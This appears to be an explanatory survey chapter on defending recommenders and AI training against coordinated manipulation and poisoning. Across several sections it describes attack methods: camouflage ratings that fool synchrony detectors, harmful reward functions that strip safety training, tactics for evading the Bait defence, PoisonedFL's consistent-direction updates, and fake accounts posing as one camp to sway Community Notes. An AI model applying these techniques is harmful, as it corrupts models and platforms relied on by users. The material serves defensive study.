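SynchroTrap, the system in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, clusters accounts whose actions are similar and loosely synchronised. It covers both fake accounts and hijacked accounts of real people. Two actions match if they do the same thing to the same target at about the same time. A common way to measure the similarity of two accounts is to divide the number of matching actions by the number of different actions the accounts have taken between them. If two accounts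 each submit 20 ratings and 12 match, their similarity is 12/28, or 43%. Two unrelated accounts with 20 ratings each and one match have a similarity of 1/39, or less than 3%.

Attackers can lower this score with camouflage. If each of the two accounts adds 100 ordinary ratings that don't match, their similarity falls from 43% to 12/228, or about 5%. Some sellers of fake Likes use similar camouflage, spreading the Likes over a longer period and having their accounts like popular pages as well.

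The operator can respond by scoring whole groups instead of pairs of accounts. One such score is the number of links inside a group divided by the total number of accounts and targets in it. If 300 attacking accounts rate the same 12 products, the score is 3,600/312, or 11.5. Camouflage ratings go to products outside the group, so they don't reduce the score. But 30,000 honest users who have rated the same 12 hit films score slightly higher, at 12.0. To correct for this, the operator can give links to popular targets less weight, for instance by dividing each link's weight by the natural logarithm of the number of accounts that rated the target. The attackers' score is then 2.0 and the honest users' score is 1.2.

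This score ignores timing, so it can catch a slow campaign that SynchroTrap might miss. It would also flag a real fan club for an obscure band, because neither the graph nor the timing shows why people act alike.

Attackers can still escape detection by using each account for only one target. The group above would then need 3,600 accounts instead of 300 for its 12 products. This extra cost is the main protection these methods offer, and it depends on the price of an account. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that put the price of hiring 100 real people to interact with a profile at between $0.80 and $3. At $3 per 100, all 3,600 accounts would cost $108.

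An attacker with a single target doesn't need to reuse accounts. The attack in *LLM Hypnosis* used 200 dishonest ratings. If 200 accounts each submit one, no two accounts share more than a single action, and the operator can see at most an unusual interest in one subject. Spread over three months, that is about two ratings a day. An attacker has time for this if the developer retrains the chatbot every few months, but not with Cursor's Tab model, which learns from about two hours of data at a time, because enough examples to have an effect must fit into one cycle.

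Reddit, whose discussions many AI companies use as a source, says it now uses language models to look for subtle patterns of coordinated fake behaviour. A spokesperson said in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) that the company's recent improvements have caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments and cut users' exposure to spam by 20%. The company did not say how many genuine posts it had removed by mistake.

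### Questions with known answers

An operator can test users' honesty by asking them to judge something whose correct answer it already knows. This is a more direct test than detecting synchronised accounts, which measures whether people behave alike. Companies that pay people to label data routinely use such tests. When Ju and colleagues had crowdworkers label the BlenderBot 3 messages, they put one conversation with a known answer into each worker's assignment and discarded all the labels of anyone who got it wrong.

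Suppose honest users answer 5% of questions with known answers incorrectly, and trolls 80%. If the operator asks everyone three such questions and excludes those who get at least two wrong, it excludes 90% of the trolls and 0.7% of the honest users. If 1% of users are trolls, a little over half of those excluded are trolls. That is better than the five-flag rule achieved with ten messages, because a known answer is stronger evidence than a doubtful test.

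Test questions with known answers are harder to use on the public than on paid labellers, who have to answer every question. Chatbot users rate only what they want to, and to test them, a developer would have to show some of them answers it knows to be bad. These tests can also miss a troll with a narrow aim, such as someone who lies only about one invented animal and answers every other question honestly. Only a test question about that animal could expose them.

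*Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses test items against customers who misuse a training service. These customers upload tasks and a reward function, a program that scores the model's responses, and the provider trains a copy of the model to earn high scores. Only that customer uses the copy, so the attack does not change other people's model, but the customer can use the copy to do harm. The paper shows that a reward function that favours harmful responses can undo a model's safety training for as little as $20. On Tinker, a commercial service, this raised the harmfulness score of the open model gpt-oss-20b from 5 to 53 on one set of harmful requests.

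Their defence secretly replaces some of the model's responses with known harmful ones, which a second model has written. In the standard set-up, six of the 24 responses to a request are bait. The customer's reward function scores all 24 without knowing which are which. The provider then calculates

δ = average score of the bait − average score of the other responses

If δ is zero or more, the provider treats the reward function as harmful and reverses the sign of every score in the group. Training then pushes the model away from whatever the customer rewarded. The bait never enters the training data.

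In the main test, a fifth of the customer's requests were harmful, and the rest came from a card game that requires arithmetic. The defence reduced the trained model's harmfulness score from 28.6 to 6.8, about the same as before training, and the model was still right 95.7% of the time in the game. In a simulated household and a simulated web shop, where undefended models became more harmful, the defence reduced the scores to 14.5 and 22.0, with almost no loss of ability.

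Early in training, the defence wrongly flagged up to 75% of the harmless groups. A model new to the card game gets every answer wrong, so the bait and the other responses all score zero and δ is zero, which the rule treats as a sign of malice. These false positives became rarer as the model improved. They did little damage because the defence reverses the rewards of a flagged group, and reversing zeros changes nothing. But an operator that banned customers on the same evidence would have banned many honest ones.

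Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the defence. This attacker guesses that the highest-scoring responses are bait and gives them zero. With the best setting, the attacker raised the share of harmful groups that escape detection from about 5% to 30%. However, the model did not become more harmful, because the attacker had also given zero to some of the model's own harmful responses and so spoiled the training.

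With only one bait response per group, the same trick worked better. The harmfulness score rose to 13.7, compared with 6.1 when the attacker didn't try to evade detection. The paper's theoretical limit on missed detections points the same way. For an attacker who makes no attempt to evade the defence, it is

2 exp(−m β² / 2C²)

where m is the number of bait responses or of other responses, whichever is smaller, β is the expected difference between their average scores, and C is the highest possible score. Even if β is as large as it can be, the limit is 10% for six bait responses. For one it is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

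Huang and colleagues leave other ways of evading Bait to future work. An obvious candidate is a reward function that scores openly harmful responses low and rewards only one particular falsehood. The defence would also be hard to use with members of the public. A program can score six harmful responses to every request, but few operators would want to show those responses to their users.

### Users who organise for good reasons

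Many honest people also coordinate, although this section has so far treated coordination as a sign of an attack. Fans agree to play a singer's new song, and some people share screenshots of hateful posts instead of replying, so that the recommender does not count the attention as approval. Gig workers in the #DeclineNow movement refused jobs together to change how an algorithm treated them. In 2023 Moritz Hardt and colleagues began the theoretical study of such campaigns under the name "algorithmic collective action".

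In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024), Joachim Baumann and Celestine Mendler-Dünner applied this approach to music. A group of fans changes its playlists so that a recommender trained on everyone's playlists will suggest a certain song to people outside the group. The researchers measure success by "amplification", which is 1 if the song's share of the recommendations matches its share of the training data, and higher if the group has more influence than its size would suggest. According to a summary by De Toni and colleagues, fans who controlled 0.01% of the training data could make a little-known artist much more visible by choosing where in their playlists to put the song.

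In threat-model terms, this is a targeted attack with a tiny attacker's share. Yet the accounts are real, each person changes only their own playlist, and the fans presumably like the song, so few people would call them malicious. A rival artist who loses listeners might disagree, and so might a listener whose recommendation reflects a campaign instead of their own taste.

Coordination can even correct a fault in the system. A recommender that learns mostly from the majority may serve people with unusual tastes badly. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) finds that, under certain conditions, a minority gets better recommendations if a group of users deliberately interacts with items the minority likes. In a simulation with a very large group, this had very little effect on the system's overall accuracy. A platform that cares only about good recommendations also gains, so using a detector to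 remove the group would make the platform's product worse. It is less clear whether a platform that wants to maximise the time people spend on it would benefit.

### When a few people press "Not Interested"

The "Not Interested" button shows how hard it can be to tell malicious users from keen ones. De Toni and colleagues studied a type of recommender that is guaranteed to keep unwanted videos below a set level. It predicts how likely each user is to reject each video and hides those above a certain risk. It sets this cut-off using a sample of users, tightening the filter until their average rate of pressing "Not Interested" is low enough.

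One cut-off applies to everybody, so people who press the button a lot affect everyone else. If K of the Q people in the sample coordinate and mark a share r of their recommendations, the expected share of unwanted videos for the others is at most

max(0, a − Kr/(Q + 1))

where a is the level the platform has promised. The attack therefore makes the filter stricter than it needs to be. This sounds harmless, but the system also hides videos that people would have enjoyed and fills the gaps with ones they have already seen.

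Honest users rarely press the button. On Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, the average rate is about 0.002%. If 1% of users press it for a tenth of what they see, they raise the average by 0.1 percentage points, which is fifty times the honest rate.

In simulations with Kuaishou data, a coordinated group of about 40 people, or 1% of users, could reduce the quality of other people's recommendations by up to 20%. Up to 80% of the recommended videos were repeats. The most damaging strategy was to mark the videos that the system considered safest, which requires knowledge of its internal risk scores. Marking videos with many likes required no such knowledge and did less harm. When 0.2% of users each marked 10% of their videos, the first strategy lowered the quality of the ranking by about 10% and the second by about 2%.

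The group could not selectively suppress one category of video. Marking only videos from that category reduced its visibility no more than marking the same number at random, because the cut-off depends on how many videos people reject, not which ones. This result is specific to the design studied, whereas the one-star campaign against CNN's app targeted a single product's rating. The study adjusted only the cut-off and never retrained the recommender, so it does not show how the same clicks would affect a model that learns from them.

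De Toni and colleagues point out that a few people who press the button often and sincerely could affect everyone in the same way as malicious users. Some may be tired of repeats, but their clicks would make the system stricter, which would produce more repeats. An operator who tried to find the malicious users would have to guess at motives. The researchers instead gave each user a personal cut-off, which limits each user's influence. This removed about 99% of the extra repeats under the strongest attack, and it works the same way whether the people pressing the button are trolls or just hard to please.

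### Poisoning in public

Some groups openly intend to do damage. The Reddit forum r/poisonai, which started in January 2026, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews. Its members post absurd stories in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. In June, the search engine DuckDuckGo gave users the false answer that Donald Trump had died of rabies, a story also posted on the forum. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, blames partly the campaign and partly the AI for combining sources poorly.

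DuckDuckGo's tool uses other companies' models to summarise pages it finds, so a false page can affect its answers immediately, but only while the tool retrieves that page. The hoax is therefore more like a false memory entry than a poisoned training example, and it is not evidence that the group corrupted a model's training.

A second project, Poison Fountain, targets training data. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) reports that people who work in AI development started the project, which asks website owners to link to pages full of wrong information so that AI companies' crawlers will collect them. Its founders say they want to draw attention to the weaknesses of AI systems. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes the wider movement as both a protest and a security concern.

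The protesters can argue that nobody asked them before training on their words, and that they have no duty to be accurate for a machine. They also post publicly, so an AI company can read the forum and exclude it from its training data. Reddit has taken no action against r/poisonai because it considers the posts clearly satirical, and a human reader would see the joke. But the people who receive the false answer see it without the context that made it funny. They did not choose to be part of the dispute, and a false claim about a medicine could hurt them more than one about a president.

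Companies use the same methods with less publicity. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reports that peptide sellers spammed a forum for "biohackers", people who experiment on their own bodies, to influence what chatbots and Google recommend. Robbie Ford of Monash University told AdNews that the difference between poisoning and a brand campaign may depend on one's perspective. But the peptide sellers hide their interest, which arguably makes them more dangerous than the members of r/poisonai, who are open about theirs.

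Coordination alone is therefore poor evidence of malice. Two better tests are whether the accounts belong to different people and whether those people mean what they submit. The playlist fans meet both tests, while a hired crowd meets only the first. The members of r/poisonai are real people, but they submit things they know to be false, so even someone who sympathises with their protest has good reason to keep their posts out of training. Operators can often check facts and identities, at least roughly, but they can seldom check sincerity when the contribution is a matter of taste. They also have an interest in treating a campaign against their product as manipulation.

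### What an accusation should lead to

The harm from a false accusation depends on what the operator does next. Under the five-flag rule, four accusations in five are wrong. If the operator only leaves the accused users' data out of training, it loses 3.3% of the honest data, and the trolls' share of the remaining data falls from 1% to 0.17%. Many operators would accept that. In SafetyMix, the combined method raised the error rate by only one percentage point when there were no trolls. If the operator instead bans everyone the five-flag rule accuses, it bans 3,247 honest people along with 834 trolls.

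Like content filters, the five-flag rule removes more honest data from some groups than from others. If speakers of the dialect from the earlier example are 2% of honest users, the rule cuts their share of the remaining honest data to 1.3%. If the operator later retrains the test on that data, the test may misjudge these speakers even more often.

Before it bans anyone, the operator can have people read the accused users' messages. Under the five-flag rule, they would read 4,081 records of ten messages each, about 4% of all the messages. A reader who knows the dialect can clear most of its speakers quickly. Ju and colleagues also mention, but did not test, having helpful users judge disputed cases, as Wikipedia's editors do with vandalism. Organised groups could volunteer as judges too, so the operator would have to check the judges.

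## Capping each user's influence

An operator that tries to identify malicious users will sometimes be wrong. An influence cap instead lets everyone contribute but limits how much each person can change, as the personal cut-offs for "Not Interested" clicks did. Some caps come with a proof that covers every attack within stated assumptions, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Without such a proof, defending a recommender can become what *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls a cat-and-mouse game, in which designers build defences against known attacks and attackers respond with new ones.

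### Why a cap per account is not enough

Suppose 10,000 honest users each give a recommender five ratings, and one attacker gives it 5,000. The attacker's share of all ratings is 9.1%. If the operator counts at most ten ratings per account, that share falls to 0.02%. But if the attacker opens 500 accounts and submits ten ratings from each, the share returns to 9.1%.

In *DSybil*, Yu, Shi and colleagues explain why it is hard to stop attackers from creating many accounts. Asking for a passport or a credit card scares honest users away. Attackers can pass text-message checks with cheap phone numbers, and can repost puzzles on their own websites for visitors to solve. Recommenders are especially vulnerable because often only 1% or 0.1% of honest users vote on any one item. At those rates, a site would need 10 million to 100 million honest users to outnumber 100,000 fake accounts on an item.

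A cap that survives fake accounts therefore has to give a new account almost no influence and let it earn more.

### The Influence Limiter

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes an algorithm that caps each user's influence. It works separately for each person who receives recommendations, or for a group who all receive the same ones. If Tina is one such person, every other user has a reputation R with respect to her, which depends on whether that user's past ratings helped to predict hers.

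The operator chooses n, the number of fake accounts the system should withstand, and c, the total damage it will accept from them. Each account starts with R = c/n.

Ratings of an item arrive one at a time. Let q be the current prediction, between 0 and 1, that Tina will like the item, and let q′ be what the recommender would predict if it took the new rating fully into account. The Influence Limiter moves the prediction only part of the way:

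q_new = q + w(q′ − q), where w = min(1, R)

If Tina later rates the item, the algorithm checks whether the rating helped. Let y be 1 if she liked the item and 0 if she didn't. With squared error as the measure of accuracy, the rater's reputation becomes

R + w[(y − q)² − (y − q′)²]

It rises if q′ was closer to the truth than q, and falls if it was further away.

An account can lose at most w in one step, and w is never more than R, so its reputation cannot fall below zero. A bad rating never adds more error than the reputation the account loses for it. This is because squared error is convex, so moving a tenth of the way towards a bad prediction adds at most a tenth of the error that moving all the way would add. For the same reason, a good rating reduces the error by at least as much as the reputation the account gains. Over all items, an account can therefore do at most c/n more harm than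 good, and n accounts together can do at most c.

For example, suppose n = 100 and c = 1, so each account starts with a reputation of 0.01. Suppose also that every prediction starts at 0.5, and a "good" rating with full weight would raise it to 0.9. An attacker honestly recommends ten items that Tina likes, then starts recommending items she dislikes.

| Rating | Weight w | New prediction | Reputation afterwards |
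|---|---|---|---|
| First honest rating | 1.0% | 0.504 | 0.012 |
| Tenth honest rating | 6.9% | 0.528 | 0.086 |
| First lie | 8.6% | 0.534 | 0.038 |
| Second lie | 3.8% | 0.515 | 0.017 |

Each honest rating multiplies the reputation by 1.24, and each lie multiplies it by 0.44. Ten honest ratings give the attacker more influence, but they also improve ten predictions. All 100 accounts together can add at most 1 to the total error, the error of one completely wrong prediction, no matter how the attacker mixes honest ratings and lies.

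An account that repeats earlier ratings earns nothing because it does not change the prediction, so the order of ratings matters. Yu and colleagues point out that when a system rewards early voters, fake accounts can rush to vote for an item that is certain to become popular and collect trust that honest users would otherwise have earned. The Influence Limiter's bound still holds in this case, but only because it counts just the immediate effect of each rating. It leaves out what honest users would have contributed a few minutes later and how a rating affects later predictions. Resnick and Sami acknowledge this gap and leave it to future work.

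### What robustness costs honest raters

The rule that limits fake accounts also limits honest newcomers. In the example, an honest rater needs 22 good ratings to reach full weight. To withstand a million fake accounts with c still at 1, the operator would have to set the starting reputation to one in a million, and an honest rater would then need 65 good ratings.

Resnick and Sami proved that the Influence Limiter discards at most on the order of log(n/c) of information from each honest rater, where n is the number of fake accounts and c is the limit on the damage they can do. They also proved that no other algorithm can do fundamentally better, because any recommender that guarantees this limit must, in the worst case, discard about log(n/c) of information from every genuine rater. Someone who rates at random can look well informed for a while. Until the system has enough evidence to distinguish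 that rater from a real expert, it has to limit the influence of both.

A logarithm grows slowly, so a large increase in n makes the recommender discard relatively little more of what honest raters contribute. But a logarithm has no upper limit, so a recommender that had to withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts would have to discard all of it and would be useless.

A recommender can also rely on the recipient's own ratings to reduce the influence of fake ones. Yan and Van Roy (2018), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, studied "linear" recommenders, whose predictions are a weighted mixture of what they would learn from honest data alone and from manipulated data alone. As a person rates more items, it becomes clearer which part of the mixture fits, so the manipulated part loses weight. If attackers supply a fraction r of the data and the person has rated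 n items, the average distortion is at most

(1/n) ln(1/(1 − r))

In the paper's example, a system predicts correctly 80% of the time without an attack. If attackers supply 10% of the ratings, it can still predict correctly 75% of the time by making new users rate about 21 items before they receive recommendations. In tests on Netflix ratings, a linear recommender stayed within the bound, but a common nearest-neighbour method, which relies on the users most similar to the recipient, far exceeded it. The bound covers only the average over all items, so an attacker who wants to promote one film could still badly distort the predictions for that film.

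### DSybil and unlimited fake accounts

DSybil assumes a limit, M, on how many fake accounts vote on any single item, though M can be enormous. Under this assumption, it can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts over time without contradicting Resnick and Sami's proof.

DSybil recommends things that are simply good or bad for a given user, such as news stories. Like the Influence Limiter, it keeps a separate record of trust for each recipient, but every account starts at zero. Users can only vote for a story, not against it. If the combined trust of a story's voters reaches a threshold, here set to 1, the story counts as "overwhelming". The algorithm recommends any overwhelming story if there is one, and otherwise picks a story at random. The recipient reads it and says whether it was good:

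- If the story was good and not overwhelming, the algorithm divides 0.5 points among the voters who had no trust, then doubles the trust of everyone who voted for it.
- If the story was bad, the algorithm halves the trust of everyone who voted for it.
- If the story was good and overwhelming, trust stays the same.

Under the last rule, fake accounts can't earn trust by voting for stories that already have enough support. Yu and colleagues accept that the rule also prevents some honest voters from earning trust.

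Suppose 10 billion fake accounts vote for the same story as an honest user with similar taste to the recipient. The honest user's share of the 0.5 points is tiny, but it takes only about 34 doublings to reach the threshold of 1. With 1,000 fake votes it would take about 11. The number of bad recommendations therefore grows in proportion to

D log M

where D is the smallest number of like-minded honest users whose votes cover most of the good items. Yu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can achieve a lower order of growth in their setting.

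A test of DSybil used a year of data from Digg, a site where users voted for news stories. Each story had 1,239 honest voters on average and up to 10 billion fake ones. About 12% of recommendations were bad under the worst possible attack. This fell to 6% if the recipient had used DSybil for a day before the attack started, and to 4% if they had used it for a month, because like-minded voters had already earned trust.

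To keep M below 10 billion, the site could require each voting account to solve a one-minute computing puzzle every week. One computer can solve about 10,000 such puzzles a week, so the attacker would need a million computers to reach 10 billion.

The guarantee depends on D being small, as it was on Digg, where a few enthusiasts voted for a large share of the good stories. A user with very unusual taste may have no like-minded voters. DSybil also needs people who stay long enough to build a record, and it doesn't handle five-star ratings.

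### Christiano's protocol

Both of these systems require a recipient to get useful ratings from the same people repeatedly. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) drops this requirement. In each of T rounds, its protocol considers a pair of users, or a user and an item such as a restaurant, and decides whether they should interact. Each interaction has a payoff between −ρ and ρ.

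A central planner keeps a table with a number P between 0 and 1 for every pair, the probability that it will let them interact. All the numbers start at 1. After each round, the planner uses the reported payoff to update the table:

P ← (1 − J − C)P + J

A learning algorithm chooses J ("join"), which moves P towards 1, and C ("cut"), which moves it towards 0. One report can change the numbers for many pairs, so two strangers can benefit from a long chain of acquaintances.

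Christiano compares the result with an ideal in which honest users somehow know each other from the start and interact only among themselves. If there are N users in total, the honest ones lose at most an amount of the order of

ρ(NT²)^(1/3)

compared with this ideal. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can share the system. The published version, Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, stresses that it holds even when most users are malicious.

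Christiano also proved that no protocol can guarantee a loss below the order of ρ(NT)^(1/2), because honest users must incur some loss to learn who is dishonest. If ρ is 1 and there are 1,000 rounds per user, the upper bound is 100 per user and the lower bound is about 32, ignoring constant factors.

N includes fake accounts, so each one an attacker adds increases the possible loss. Christiano assumes verifiable identities and admits that the bounds are too loose to discourage an attacker who can create accounts cheaply. One suggested remedy is a refundable deposit large enough to cover any damage a new user might do. With plausible numbers, the protocol might also need tens of thousands of interactions per user to work well, and few services could offer that many.

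| | Influence Limiter | DSybil | Christiano's protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on harm | At most c in total | Of the order of D log M bad recommendations per recipient | Of the order of ρ(NT²)^(1/3) for all honest users together |
| Fake accounts | At most n, chosen in advance | Unlimited over time, but at most M votes per item | Any number, but each adds to the possible loss |
| Main requirement | The recipient later rates the same items | Like-minded users who vote for most of the good items | Verifiable identities and honest reports |

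All three learn from the experience of the people they are meant to protect, whereas many practical reputation systems reward agreement with a group decision. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes such a system for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. It gives newcomers the lowest voting weight and caps everyone else's. An agent's reputation rises when its vote matches the final decision. In a simulation with 100 agents under difficult conditions, 80.7% of the entries the system accepted were sound, compared with 74.0% under majority voting. But if attackers controlled the decisions, they would also earn reputation. Johnson leaves a full analysis of such attacks to later work.

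### Clipping each user's update

These systems weigh votes on separate items. When a developer trains one model on everyone's data, a simpler cap is to limit how far each user can move the model's parameters in one round. This is called clipping. If a user's update u is longer than a limit τ, the operator shortens it to length τ and keeps its direction:

u ← u · min(1, τ/‖u‖)

Suppose the operator averages updates from 50 users, most of length 1, but one user is an attacker who sends an update of length 1,000. That update shifts the average by 20 without clipping, but by 0.02 if the operator clips updates to a maximum length of τ = 1.

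Most research on clipping comes from federated learning, in which each user's device trains the model on that user's data and sends the operator only the resulting update. Google has used federated learning to improve next-word suggestions in its Gboard keyboard. An operator that trains on its own servers can apply the same cap by combining all of a user's examples into one update and clipping that update.

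Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that clipping and similarly simple defences are enough in practice. Researchers had often assumed that attackers controlled 20% to 50% of the devices. Gboard has about a billion installations, so controlling a quarter of them would take 250 million phones. The paper puts the realistic maximum at 0.01% for attackers who break into devices and send made-up updates, and at 0.1% for those who can only change the data on a device. Even 0.01% of Gboard's installations would be 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at the paper's price of $25 each.

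They then measured how much attacks of this size reduced accuracy when the operator simply averaged the updates, with no defence:

| Task | No attack | Poisoned data on 0.1% of devices | Made-up updates from 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Photographs (CIFAR10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

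Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust. This seems too generous, since made-up updates reduced accuracy by up to ten percentage points, and the researchers themselves describe smaller losses as significant for a real product. The case for simple defences is stronger, because attackers who controlled 1% of devices reduced accuracy by less than one point in most settings when these defences were in place. Limiting how much data each device could contribute was also very effective against poisoned data.

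Clipping did little harm to accuracy in these tests. When there was no attack, accuracy on the photographs was 86.6% both with and without clipping. A more elaborate method called Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, reached just 46.9%. But average accuracy can stay the same while accuracy falls for some users. Users with unusual data tend to send larger updates, so the cap shortens theirs most.

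### Replies to the case for simple defences

*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) showed that capping each user's influence in each round does not limit the total effect over many rounds. Older attacks often pushed a parameter up in one round and down in the next, so much of their effect cancelled out. In the paper's attack, PoisonedFL, the attacker picks a random direction at the start and sends fake updates that push the model that way in every round. If the defence seems to be filtering out these updates, the attacker makes them smaller.

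If a sixth of the devices are fake and τ is 1, the fake devices can shift the average by up to 0.17 per round. Over 1,000 rounds, these shifts would add up to only about 5 if their directions were unrelated, but could reach 167 if they were all in the same direction, minus whatever honest updates undid. Limiting the model's total movement addresses this problem but also restrains honest learning.

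PoisonedFL broke eight defences, including clipping, and in many cases reduced the model to random guessing. The attacker did not need to know which defence was in use or see any honest user's data. When the researchers designed a detector for updates that kept pointing in the same direction, the attacker could evade it by reversing a small random part of each update.

Other results also count against the optimistic view. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, tailored attacks to several newer defences based on clipping or filtering, and broke them. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, found that about 40% of the papers on such defences used simplistic attacks, and about 30% tested the defences only on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which models are naturally hard to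 poison.

The two sides disagree mainly about how easily an attacker can add fake participants. Xie and colleagues' standard set-up had one fake device for every five genuine ones, far above the range that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. Xie and colleagues defend this by noting that an attacker can simulate many phones on a laptop with free software instead of breaking into real ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that operators already keep out such fakes, and say that a company facing millions of them should fix that before it uses federated learning. The optimistic results therefore apply to services that check devices well, and provide little evidence about websites where anyone can open an account.

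They also concern general damage rather than damage on a particular subject. A clipped update still points in the direction the attacker chose, and a few such updates may be enough to corrupt the model on a subject that honest users' data rarely covers.

### Differential privacy

Clipping limits how much each user can change the parameters, but a small change in the parameters can sometimes have a large effect on behaviour. Differential privacy limits the effect on behaviour directly. Researchers developed it to protect people's data, by making sure that nobody can tell from a system's output whether a particular person took part. This requires that each person's data barely affects the output, which also limits the influence of a malicious user.

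The operator caps each user's contribution and then adds random noise large enough to hide it. A method is differentially private with parameter ε if, for every possible outcome,

Pr(outcome with the user's data) ≤ e^ε · Pr(outcome without it)

If an attacker adds k records, each under the same cap, the factor becomes e^(kε). For ε = 0.1, ten poisoned records can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. With a hundred records, the limit rises to about 22,000 times, which is too high to offer any protection in practice.

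Suppose a filter blocks a phrase when more than 100 users report it, and each user counts only once. For ε = 0.1, the operator adds noise to the count from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10, which exceeds a positive number t with probability ½e^(−t/10). If 60 honest users report the phrase, the noise must exceed 40 for the filter to block it, which happens 0.9% of the time. Ten fake reports raise this to 2.5%, an increase by the maximum permitted factor of 2.7, and a hundred raise it to 99.9%.

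To limit the effect of 100 fake accounts to a factor of 2.7, the operator would need to lower ε from 0.1 to 0.01, which requires ten times as much noise. Even at ε = 0.1, the noise has a typical size of about 14. That hardly matters for a phrase that 10,000 people report, but it can hide the reports of 20 people about an insult used only against their community. As with the Influence Limiter, protecting against more fake accounts makes the system less useful to honest users, and here it affects small groups most.

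Many methods for training large models use a weaker version of differential privacy, which allows a small probability δ that the bound fails. This probability also grows with the number of poisoned records.

### Community Notes

A system can also cap the influence of a whole group of like-minded users. Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X, lets contributors write short notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes as helpful or not. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta uses the same kind of algorithm.

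The system learns each rater's viewpoint from past ratings. *Understanding Birdwatch*, an explanation that uses the system's earlier name, gives the equation for the predicted rating of note n by user u:

r_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the overall tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous this user is. The numbers f_u and f_n represent the viewpoints of the user and the note, so their product is positive when the viewpoints match and negative when they clash. The term i_n is the note's helpfulness after accounting for viewpoint. X publishes notes for which i_n is high enough.

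Suppose raters belong to two camps, with f_u = 1 and f_u = −1, and μ is 0.3. Everyone is equally generous, so i_u is 0. If the whole first camp rates a note as helpful (1) and the whole second camp rates it as unhelpful (0), the ratings fit i_n = 0.2 and f_n = 0.5. If 90% of the first camp and 70% of the second find another note helpful, i_n is 0.5 and f_n is only 0.1. With a threshold of 0.4, only the second note appears. Ten times as many votes from the first camp would not help the partisan note, because the model already expects that camp to like it. (The real system also penalises large values of these terms, which changes the numbers somewhat.)

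An attacker can get round this by pretending to belong to the other camp. Suppose each camp has 100 raters. If 67 fake accounts build a record of voting with the second camp and then rate the partisan note as helpful, 40% of that camp's apparent members support it. This raises i_n to 0.4 and the note appears. To suppress the other note, the attacker needs only 41 such accounts.

*Gaming Consensus* (2026) demonstrates an attack of this kind on the core model, in which coordinated groups fabricate agreement between opposing sides. The attack needs no software bug. The paper does not show that such groups could control notes on X, because the company combines this model with other components that look for abuse and coordinated rating. The paper also estimates how much effort manipulation takes, which helps explain why those components are needed.

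Suppression may be the greater danger, since it only requires enough raters to call good notes unhelpful. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated a coordinated group that rated normally except on helpful notes with a particular slant. When the group made up about 20% of raters, none of those notes were published, while other notes were unaffected. An operator might notice the fall in published notes with that slant. Raters who rejected helpful notes regardless of slant broke the system while making up an even smaller share.

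Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, attribute part of the weakness to the model giving every rater equal influence once it has accounted for viewpoint. They propose to estimate each rater's quality and give better raters more weight. Raters would then earn their influence, as in the Influence Limiter. However, the Influence Limiter could check a prediction against Tina's own later ratings, and a disputed political claim often has no such test. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), nobody has formally described what this type of algorithm guarantees, so researchers have to experiment to find out. X has tightened its thresholds. Since late 2025 it has also used a second model to publish notes with fewer ratings, which may help useful notes appear but probably gives each rater more influence over them.

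The requirement for agreement can also keep accurate notes from appearing. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of false claims about the US midterm elections in the weeks before the vote, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Only 13 of the false posts carried a correction. The cause is unclear from these figures alone, since some posts may have had no note, or too few people may have rated it in time. But the two camps seldom agree about elections, and the model cannot distinguish a misleading note from an accurate one that one camp refuses to call helpful.

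## Limiting how fast the system adapts, and undoing bad updates

An influence cap limits what each account can change, but not what thousands of accounts can change together. Operators can also limit how fast or how far the whole system changes, whoever supplied the data. Such an adaptation limit works even if the operator cannot tell which accounts belong to an attacker, but it also makes the system learn more slowly from honest users.

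### Dragging an anomaly detector

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Marius Kloft and Pavel Laskov calculated how far an attacker can push a simple detector of a type that protects web servers. The detector represents each request as a list of numbers and keeps the average, c, of the requests it has learned from. It raises an alarm about any request further than a distance r from c and learns from the rest, so c moves with the traffic.

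The attacker wants to send a malicious request, A, that lies outside the radius. To get it accepted, the attacker first sends other requests on the line from the centre, c, towards A, each as far out as the detector will accept. Each one moves the centre slightly towards A, so the next can lie further out.

Let D be the distance the centre has moved, measured in radii. Suppose the detector has learned from n requests and keeps counting all of them. The first poisoned request moves the centre by 1/(n + 1) of a radius and the second by 1/(n + 2), because each new request is a smaller part of a growing average. After i poisoned requests,

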